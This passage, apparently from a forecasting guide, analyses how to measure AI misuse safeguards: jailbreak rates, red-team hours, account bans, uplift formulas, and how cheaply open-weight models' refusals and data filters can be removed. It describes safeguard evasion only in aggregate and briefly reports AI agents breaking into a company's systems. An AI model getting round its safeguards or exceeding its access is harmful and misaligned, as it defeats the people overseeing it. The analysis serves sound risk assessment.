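| 8.5% (Astra's rate) | 36% | 83% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 41% (Sol's rate) | 93% | Over 99.9% |

If a filter stops nine requests in ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. By then, Astra's large advantage over Sol on a single try has mostly disappeared.

A high jailbreak success rate can overstate an attacker's chance of success when the attack needs many answers. If it needs 30 answers and each has a 95% chance of getting through, all 30 get through on the first try only 21% of the time (0.95^30). Allowing one retry for each blocked request raises that to 93%, so a criterion has to specify whether testers may retry.

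These calculations assume that tries are independent, which they often aren't. As with benchmark scores, the same questions may succeed or fail every time, which is likely when a filter targets certain topics. An attacker with one particular question would then gain nothing by retrying. A universal jailbreak also makes successes occur together. If 95% of attackers have one that works on every question and the other 5% have nothing, 95% of attackers get all 30 answers, compared with 21% if tries were independent. The chance of success per try can also rise or fall over time, as attackers learn from failed tries and developers patch weaknesses and flag accounts.

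One test in OpenAI's Astra system card avoids the independence assumption. Automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over a conversation, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. A question writer can specify n in the criterion and use the published result directly. However, OpenAI ran this test without its production filters, so the result describes the model's own refusals rather than the product customers use.

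The choice of requests can also exaggerate progress from old models to new ones. OpenAI made a separate fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models that it had instructed to get past GPT models, and it expected its older models to do badly on them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which reduces the separate risk that the new model may do well only because it was trained on similar prompts.

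Some refusal rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. SecureBio was checking where the product drew the line between harmful and benign requests, so the remaining 17.1% is not a jailbreak success rate. The compliance rates Bowen and colleagues measured have the same limit. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers that got through varied a lot in risk.

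### Success over a whole task

OpenAI is less worried about a single dangerous biology answer than about a series of them, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed. In cybersecurity, it also plans for users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful operation. A test that checks each request separately could record no jailbreak in such an operation.

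A whole-task test measures whether the attacker completes the task. OpenAI ran previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, where a model earns credit for progress towards a working exploit. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit. OpenAI also searched for new methods, found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and then put mitigations in place.

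A whole-task score may be low because the safeguards held, because the jailbreak worked but damaged the answers, or because the model lacked the skill. Only a run of the raw model on the same tasks can rule out a lack of skill. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Astra on the full ExploitBench benchmark, so lack of skill would not explain a jailbreak that yields no exploits there. On a benchmark where the raw model solves 10% of the tasks, the same result would be weak evidence about safeguards.

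Whole-task tests usually have the model do the work as an agent. That suits a question about cyberattacks, but in biology a person would have to follow the model's answers in a laboratory, and the novice trials showed how much of the benefit can be lost at that step.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the best-known figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

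If the same 40-fold increase happened again, the next system would take nearly 300 hours to jailbreak. A forecaster shouldn't rely on that, because the trend rests on two systems and progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A question about "a universal jailbreak" that doesn't name a subject could resolve on a jailbreak for other harmful content.

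Capability trends are little help in forecasting these hours. Across the models in a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that ability explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences, so a company's spending and policy are better guides to the next model's resistance than the model's benchmark scores.

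The hours measure how long it took an expert to find a jailbreak. Someone who reads about one online can use it with almost no effort, while the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. So 7 hours could greatly overstate or understate the time a particular attacker needs.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks before release. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations and reports that none found a jailbreak meeting its severity criteria. They had more access than customers do, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request, so their failure is stronger evidence than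 a failure by outsiders would be. But OpenAI's own searches, which had even more access, including to the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks.

A question asking whether "an external red team" would jailbreak Astra before launch would probably have resolved no. If it had said "any red team", the judge would have had to decide whether the jailbreaks OpenAI found in-house were universal, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they were.

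"Hours" can also mean computer time. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used by the model under attack. Two thousand GPUs could do that work in 100 hours of clock time. A cap of "100 hours" is therefore very different for a human team than for an automated search, unless the criterion also limits computing power.

### Time until the user is cut off

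An attacker whose jailbreak works one time in ten needs about 300 requests to collect 30 answers, and the developer may notice any of the blocked ones. If each blocked request carries a 1% risk of a ban, the attacker has about a 7.5% chance of getting all 30 answers before being banned. With a jailbreak that works 95% of the time, the chance is about 98%. Detection therefore does most to stop attackers whose jailbreaks often fail. Per-request success rates can't show this effect because they treat each request separately.

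OpenAI can respond to a risky account with extra monitoring, tighter refusals, loss of access to its most capable biology or cyber features, suspension or a ban. In describing these measures for Astra, OpenAI does not say how long it typically takes to act, and it notes that thresholds differ between products. A question that depended on detection time would need the developer to publish a figure it may prefer to keep from attackers.

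A published average detection time could still mislead. Suppose 100 people misuse a product and the developer catches 40 of them, half within two days. The median time to detection would be two days, but that figure excludes the 60 people who are still misusing the product. A criterion should therefore use the share of all test accounts that the developer cut off within a stated time, which requires testers who know how many accounts were misusing the product.

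An attacker may also be able to replace a banned account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests converting bans into hours. Red-team testers keep their accounts, since repeated bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, but the developer tells each tester when a ban would have come and adds time to that tester's total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. If a replacement takes five hours and a tester would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 20 hours.

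### What survives a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than the raw model. The safeguards may cut parts of the answer, or the attacker may have to ask for something slightly different from what they want. A novice may not notice that the help is worse.

Red teams have reported that jailbroken models lose anywhere from almost none to all of their capability. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. But some of its comparisons measured how many hours an expert needed to reach that accuracy, so the small loss partly reflects which jailbreaks qualified. The institute also warns that the compliance it measured in the 10-minute and 7-hour tests may be a poor guide to risk, because a compliant answer may be inaccurate or unusable by a novice. Penligent reports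 that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to preserve performance on public hacking benchmarks, while the old jailbreaks that OpenAI tried on Astra produced no qualifying exploits.

OpenAI's outside testers for Astra first checked whether a jailbreak gave access to help that the policies forbid. If it did, they measured how much capability the jailbroken model had lost. For cyber jailbreaks, they screened with a small part of ExploitBench and then ran the full benchmark. A question writer can use the same two-step test, since a jailbreak that fails either step gives an attacker little help.

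When a jailbreak lowers a model's score, it lowers uplift by a larger proportion, because uplift is only the gain over what the attacker would score alone. Suppose a raw model scores 58% on a test, a jailbroken one scores 46%, and the attacker would score 22% with no model. The jailbroken model keeps 79% of the raw score but only two thirds of the uplift (24 points out of 36). The same drop in score removes a larger share of the uplift for an attacker who already knows more.

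### From jailbreaks to uplift

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much a safeguarded product helps attackers. Let p0 be an attacker's chance of success without AI and p1 the chance with the raw model. Let a be the share of attackers who get through the safeguards, and r the part of the uplift that survives the jailbreak. Those who fail stay at p0, and those who get through reach p0 + r(p1 − p0). The average is

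success with the product = p0 + a·r·(p1 − p0).

If p0 = 5%, p1 = 20%, a = 30% and r = 0.7 (values invented for illustration), the product raises success to 8.2%, or 1.6 times the baseline, while the raw model would raise it to 20%, or four times the baseline. Changing a and r gives very different results.

| Case (all values invented) | a | r | Success with the product | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
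| Starting values | 30% | 0.7 | 8.2% | 1.6 times |
| Few attackers get through | 5% | 0.7 | 5.5% | 1.1 times |
| The jailbreak costs no quality | 30% | 1.0 | 9.5% | 1.9 times |
| Most attackers get through | 80% | 0.7 | 13.4% | 2.7 times |
| Most get through, at no cost in quality | 80% | 1.0 | 17.0% | 3.4 times |

The product a·r is the share of the raw uplift that reaches attackers, 21% in the starting case. A trial with an internet group, a product group and a raw-model group would measure that share directly, without separate estimates of a and r.

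A forecaster can also start from a given uplift and solve for the share of attackers who would have to get through. For the product to double the baseline success rate, a·r has to reach p0/(p1 − p0), which is one third here. With r at 0.7, that share is about 48%. A forecaster who thinks that unlikely should give "twofold uplift from the public product" a low probability, even if "fourfold uplift from the raw model" is nearly certain.

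There is better evidence for r than for a. The UK institute's results suggest that r may be close to 1 for the strongest jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have measured a, the share of real attackers who get through. A per-request rate is not a substitute for that share, and neither is the 89.6% of novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues who mentioned no difficulty with safeguards.

The formula also treats all attackers as alike, which tends to make its estimate too low, because the people who can defeat the safeguards are often the ones who gain most from the model. Suppose half the attackers are skilled, with p0 = 8%, p1 = 35% and a 55% chance of getting through, while the same figures for the unskilled half are 2%, 5% and 5%. The averages are still 5%, 20% and 30%, but with r at 0.7 the success rate is 10.2%, twice the baseline instead of 1.6 times. An attacker who fails to get through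 may also turn to an open-weight model, in which case his chance of success stays above p0.

### The uplift model in a safety case

Clymer and colleagues build a more detailed model for a hypothetical developer that wants to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They model safeguards as delaying attackers rather than stopping some and letting others through.

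The developer starts with a curve showing a novice's chance of success against time spent with the raw model. Red-teamers then work through a set of harmful requests on the safeguarded product, and the developer records how long each red-teamer spends evading safeguards. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the raw model's), and red-teamers move on to the next request once an answer scores high enough, so lower-quality answers add to the recorded time.

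If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day and needs E(n) days to get past the safeguards for n requests, the new curve follows from

p_product(n/Q + E(n)) = p_raw(n/Q).

With the product, the attacker gets as far as he would have with the raw model, but E(n) days later. Suppose an attack needs 60 requests at three a day, or 20 days. If a universal jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and is never patched, it delays the attack by about one working day. If the developer patches every day and each replacement takes another 7 hours, the attacker spends 140 extra hours, or about 17 working days. A jailbreak that takes a red team 7 hours to find can therefore add a trivial delay or nearly double the length of the attack, depending on how fast the developer patches.

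The next input is how long attackers persist, which the team would get by surveying experts. Risk is then

number of attempts × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how the time attackers invest is distributed. The uplift is the risk with the product minus the risk with no AI assistant. (The paper's equation for the second quantity uses the raw model's curve, apparently a misprint.) If half the attackers willing to spend 20 days would give up before day 37, the safeguards have stopped roughly half of them from getting that far. This is how the model arrives at something like a, from measured hours and an estimate of patience.

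This model's strength is that it turns red-team hours into a change in risk. Its weakest input is the estimate of patience, because experts have few examples to draw on. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, they assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which ignores the possibility that a jailbroken model ruins an attempt with a confident mistake. They argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of the assumptions, but they think a safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough for serious harm, which may exclude some cyberattacks.

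In their simulation, with the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers need time to use it. A developer that fixes the problem within a month stays under the limit. A question that resolves yes when anyone reports a universal jailbreak would resolve on the first day, perhaps because of a weakness that never helps an attacker. Requiring that the jailbreak still work 30 days after the developer learns of it would make the question track the risk more closely.

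### Capping the effort

Someone will probably jailbreak any product with enough effort, so a criterion with no limit on effort is close to a forecast of whether anyone will try. A criterion that counts only jailbreaks found "by an independent team within 100 hours" is much more informative. In the safety case, the shortest misuse attempts take two weeks of work, so a jailbreak that took more than 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, would at least double their length.

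The cap needs some detail to work:

- It should count the hours of everyone on the team, including failed approaches, and limit computing power. Otherwise ten people could spend 100 hours each.
- It should specify access. Testers with ordinary accounts face what attackers face, while testers who can see which filter blocked them will finish sooner.
- It should say whether testers learn if an answer is correct. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers who already know the answers can tell when the model is wrong, an advantage a novice lacks.
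- It should specify how many teams may try. If each of five independent teams has a 20% chance of success within the cap, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

Testers' incentives also matter, so Clymer and colleagues recommend testers who hold no shares in the developer and earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards. They would also let testers buy jailbreaks on black markets, within a novice's budget, because real attackers can. A question about a public product should probably count jailbreaks already in circulation, including the time it takes to find and apply them.

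For the police unit, a criterion might read: "Resolves yes if, by 31 December 2027, a team independent of the developer reports that it found a single jailbreak for the public product within 100 person-hours, using ordinary accounts with all safeguards on. The jailbreak must work on at least 80% of a set of 50 or more harmful biology requests that the team did not use to develop it, and the answers must score at least 70% as high as the raw model's. It must still work 30 days after the developer learns of it." The team can keep the requests and the jailbreak private and publish only the hours and scores.

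Few outside teams have a raw version of the model to test, so few can resolve a question that requires a comparison with it. A question writer who expects this to be a problem can use a fixed score on a named test instead, but that score would reflect both the model's ability and how much the jailbreak reduces it.

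## Allowing for open-weight release

A cap on jailbreak effort matters only while attackers need the protected product. An attacker who can't get past its safeguards may be able to download an open-weight model instead.

A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't reach a copy that someone else runs, and refusal training is easy to remove, so anyone who can run an open model can use it without these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that this loss of protection is permanent, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

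Refusals had little effect when AISI tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, so the testers needed a few extra attempts. AISI did little to bring out the models' best performance, so it thinks its scores slightly understate their abilities.

### RAND's biology study

In 2026 a team at the American research organisation RAND, including the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Guerra reports that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and strip its safeguards. In her account of the study, she doesn't name the models or say how much it cost to remove the safeguards, so a question writer can't take a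 threshold or a budget from it.

Evaluators of cyber skills have found a wider gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings may be right, because open models could be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking.

Guerra also warns that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test, weaponise and release the agent, and could fail at any stage. Testing how much a model helps along the whole path is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. In August she said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A forecaster should therefore expect an open model's test score to rise faster than an attacker's chance of success.

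### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers made one version that almost never refused requests and kept its general ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

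On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology-trained version beat the human expert baseline. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, even the trained version scored below the experts.

The researchers mainly compared the trained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. It also scored lower in cybersecurity. On four tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

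The biology result was reassuring, but only narrowly. The trained model was close to o3 on several tests, and OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The researchers used OpenAI's best in-house techniques, which few attackers could match on the same budget, but the exercise still did not set a strict upper limit.

Question writers can borrow the idea of an attacker with a stated budget. A criterion might read: "Resolves yes if, by 31 December 2027, a developer or independent evaluator publishes a score of at least 0.60 on the named test for an open-weight model, with or without alterations costing up to $100,000 in computing." Without a budget limit, "an open-weight model with its safeguards removed" could mean anything from a model altered cheaply to one put through a million-dollar training programme.

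Another part of the method, the comparison with existing open models, suits a release decision better than a forecast. OpenAI gave extra weight to how far gpt-oss went beyond models that people could already download, because a developer can do so little after release. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a later open model, which performed at or below the level of similar models, including gpt-oss-120b. Each release can therefore become part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each beat the best existing open model by two points, each one adds little, but together they add 20 points. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't move with each release.

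### What later models have changed

"Below o3" is no longer a good description of open models. On a general capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the index measures general ability, so it can't establish that Kimi K2.6 has reached High in biology. But we can no longer infer from gpt-oss being below High that the best open models are too.

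Recent biology comparisons cover many more models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares its model with twelve open ones, from gpt-oss-120b to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The testers asked each model each knowledge question in a single turn, without tools, which is far from the worst case. They also had to correct for some models copying a stray symbol from the instructions, which would have made the software treat their answers as missing. Without that correction, a judge could have underestimated those models' capabilities.

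Worst-case tests of open models are rare, so the wording above also accepts a score from an unaltered model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Filtering the training data

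Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. This safeguard is more likely than refusal training to keep working after the weights are released, because users would have to teach the model knowledge that a model trained to refuse already has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of language models. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text meant to restore the knowledge, whereas a few hundred steps often undo safeguards that developers add after the main training.

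But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on a high-end chip and costs about $50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and some don't. On the same evidence, a question asking whether a filter "withstands 10,000 steps of retraining" could resolve yes while one asking whether it "costs more than $100 to undo" resolves no.

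The strength of the filter matters too. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had no such reduction. After training both to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had more success with models they trained from scratch on filtered data, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline. If that means the models' lead over guessing shrank by a third, a model that scored 55% on a test with four options per question, 30 points above chance, would drop to 45%.

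The protein study, by Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and several universities, tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. Protein language models learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences, and their developers usually release the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins, and measured how well they handled viral and other proteins.

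On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins from the smallest model size to the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models handled best. For several other viral families, the loss was small or too uncertain to measure.

It was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 at 650 million and $47–79 at 3 billion. If the cost kept rising at the same rate, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost between $1,300 and $16,000. This is a very rough extrapolation from protein models to sizes nobody has tested, but it suggests that scale alone won't make recovery too expensive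 for a funded group.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. They also didn't count the effort of finding the missing data, which for proteins is mostly public. In their tests, a model without data on a viral family didn't pick up the skill from other families, so limiting access to the data could keep a filter effective for longer. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* gives less reason for optimism about current filters. In its tests, further training quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and the filtered models may already have shown signs of dual-use knowledge.

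A filtered model's score on the day of release can be much lower than its score a week later. A question writer who wants to know what attackers can get from the model should ask for its score after a stated amount of retraining. The release-day score is enough for a question about novices who can't retrain a model.

### How far open models trail

The lag is the time between the release of an open model and the release of the closed model it matches. Estimates depend on the subject and the test.

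| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more than 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |

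Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to about eight points on its index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's overall estimate for cyber skills is 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also says these results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so a forecaster shouldn't use 4–7 months for biology. RAND's phrase "quite comparable" suggests that the biology gap is small, but RAND doesn't estimate it in months.

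Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, gives the newest figure, 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests and their ranges overlap, so these figures don't show that the cyber gap has widened since July. In the same month as AISI's estimate, a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed American models on cyber.

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that the private figure may be too high, because testers often protect their questions by running open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

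The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so any lag behind o3 is four months longer if the judge counts from the announcement. A closed model that never reaches the public may have no release date to count from.

All of these figures describe the past. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. A model can also be dangerous while it lags behind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

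### The open model in the uplift formula

The basic formula leaves attackers who fail to jailbreak the product with their original chance of success, p0. If a capable open model is available, they can do better. Let s be the chance of success for those who get through, which is p0 + r(p1 − p0), and let q be the chance with the best open model available. If everyone who fails to get through switches to that model, then

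success = a·s + (1 − a)·q.

With the earlier invented values, s is 15.5% and 30% of attackers can jailbreak the product. If q, the success rate with the open model, is 14% (also invented), overall success is 0.3 × 15.5% + 0.7 × 14%, or about 14.5%, compared with 8.2% without the open model. If q is higher than s, even the attackers who could jailbreak the product would do better with the open model, so overall success is q.

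The open model also reduces how much the product's safeguards can lower the risk. If every attacker got past them, the success rate would be 15.5%. Perfect safeguards would cut that to 5% if there were no open models, but only to 14% when there are. Making the product twice as hard to jailbreak would therefore hardly change the risk, although safeguards would matter again if the developer's next model were far ahead of the open ones.

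The question also has to state the baseline for uplift. A 14.5% success rate is 2.9 times the 5% rate with the internet alone, but only 1.04 times the 14% rate with the tools an attacker would otherwise use, which now include the open model. A question about whether a new product gives attackers "at least twofold uplift" therefore resolves yes on the first baseline and no on the second. The internet-only baseline suits a question about how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the existing-tools baseline suits a question about what one company's release adds.

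Some attackers won't be able to use the open model. If h is the share of blocked attackers who can use it, q in the formula becomes h·q + (1 − h)·p0.

| Blocked attackers who can use the open model (h) | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| 20% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 11.3% |
| All | 14.5% |

A forecaster can estimate q from the raw results of a closed model whose age roughly equals the lag in the relevant subject. The effect of the lag on a dated forecast is a separate calculation.

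### Whether the open model will stay available

Forecasters who think this term will shrink can argue that developers may stop releasing weights, that filters may improve, or that hardware will keep most people from using the models.

Companies show some signs of becoming more cautious about release. Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a commentary on American policy, that even Meta, long the strongest advocate of open weights, shipped its most capable model as a closed one. Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, Abdullahi reported for eWeek in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Sophie notes that Chinese companies are still publishing weights.

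Governments are doing little to stop open-weight releases. The American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Defenders also want these models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

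Even a complete halt wouldn't reduce q, because existing copies would remain. It would only stop q from rising, and perhaps not for long. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More groups can then afford to build it, even if no one gives it away.

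Better filters face a similar limit because attackers can use any model ever released. Suppose a filter cuts the next open model's q from 14% to 8%, but an older, unfiltered model gives 10%. Attackers will use the older model, and overall success will be about 11.7%, compared with 14.5% without the filter. The filter will help more as the frontier moves further beyond the last unfiltered release. That benefit depends on nearly every leading developer filtering its data, and on recovery costing far more than it did in the protein study.

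The hardware argument is probably the strongest of the three for lone novices, at least for now. The largest open models need more computing power than a home computer has. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that smaller models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. Attackers can also rent hardware. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched.

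Those prices are a poor guide to h. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, cautions that neither the lag nor the advertised price measures what a particular actor would have to spend to obtain a model or carry out an attack. Nobody seems to have measured how many would-be attackers could set up and alter a large open model. RAND judges this to be within reach of "many capable actors", which supports a high h for organised groups but is little evidence about novices working alone.

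## One capability threshold forecast under four wordings

If it takes four months for an open model to match today's best closed model, that open model will arrive too late for a question that closes in three. Suppose, for example, that no model has yet scored 80% on a hacking benchmark, and a forecasting question about that score closes in 12 months. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some developer's raw model will reach 80% by then.

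The benchmark and probabilities in this example are invented. The two lags, four and seven months, are close to what Epoch AI and AISI have measured for open models.

| Wording | What resolves the question yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A. Any raw model | A version that answers nearly everything scores 80%, whether or not it is on sale | 50% |
| B. Public product in ordinary use | A product on general sale scores 80% with its safeguards on, and refusals count as failures | 10% |
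| C. Public product after a capped jailbreak effort | Testers get 80% from the product within 100 person-hours | 30% |
| D. Open-weight model, any modification | Someone gets 80% from downloadable weights, altered in any way | 37% with a four-month lag, 25% with seven |

The 10% forecast for the public product assumes that it crosses the threshold in one of every five cases where the raw model does (50% × 0.2). In the other four, the developer doesn't release the model for general sale, or its filters block enough of the benchmark to bring the score below 80%.

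The 30% assumes that testers can reach 60% of crossings within the cap (50% × 0.6). That share may be too high, because the jailbroken product must also score at least 80%. If a jailbreak lowers the score by 5% of its value, the raw model needs about 84%. A raw model that scores 81% would then resolve the raw-model question yes and the jailbreak question no, even though the jailbreak worked.

The open-weight answer depends on when the crossing happens. The example assumes a constant rate, so in each month that begins without a crossing, the chance of one is the same, about 5.6%. The chance that some raw model has crossed by month t is then

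P(crossed by month t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/12).

With a four-month lag, an open model can cross the threshold before the question closes only if a closed one has crossed it by month 8. That gives a probability of 1 − 0.5^(8/12), or 37%. With a seven-month lag, the closed model has to cross by month 5, which gives 25%.

A forecaster who instead spread the 50% evenly over the year would get 33% and 21%. The constant rate puts more of the first crossings early, because a first crossing can happen in a later month only if nobody has crossed already. Varying the lag makes little difference. If it is one month half the time and seven months the other half, the answer is 36%.

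All of this assumes that no closed model had crossed the threshold when the question opened. If one had crossed it three months earlier, an open model would be expected to follow within weeks, and the open-weight question would almost certainly resolve yes. A question writer should therefore check the closed models' scores before setting a threshold for open ones.

### Accessible to attackers

The police unit doesn't care whether a criminal uses a jailbroken product or an open model. Its question should resolve yes if either reaches 80%, and the forecaster then has to combine the 30% and 37% forecasts.

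Adding the probabilities of the two routes, 30% and 37%, gives 67%. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − (0.70 × 0.63), or 56%. Neither figure can be right, because both exceed the 50% chance that any raw model crosses the threshold. Both routes depend on a raw model crossing, so the forecaster has to start with the chance of that and then estimate how likely such a model is to become accessible by at least one route.

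Out of 100 equally likely ways the year could go, no raw model crosses the threshold in 50. In 37, one crosses in the first eight months, and an open model follows before the question closes. In the remaining 13, one crosses in the last four months, too late for an open model to follow, so attackers need a jailbreak. Testers find one in 60% of those 13 cases, or about eight. The total is 37 + 8 = 45 of the 100 cases, or 45%.

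In general, if F(t) is the chance of a crossing by month t, L is the lag and c is the share of crossings that testers can reach by jailbreak,

P(accessible) = F(12 − L) + c × [F(12) − F(12 − L)].

A seven-month lag gives 25% + 0.6 × 25%, or 40%.

The formula uses the same c for every crossing, but jailbreak success probably depends on when the crossing occurs. A red team that gets the product three weeks before the deadline may not finish its 100 hours. An early crossing also leaves time for better products, some of which will score far enough above 80% to stay there even with a weak jailbreak. If jailbreaking succeeds for 60% of early crossings but only 30% of those in the last four months, the forecast falls from 30% to 26% under the jailbreak wording and from 45% to 41% under the combined one.

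c affects the combined answer only when the crossing comes late. If the crossing comes in month 2, the question resolves yes whether or not anyone jailbreaks the product, because an open model arrives in month 6. Those four months could matter a great deal to the police. A question that asks for the date of first access can capture that difference, which a yes-or-no question with a single deadline misses.

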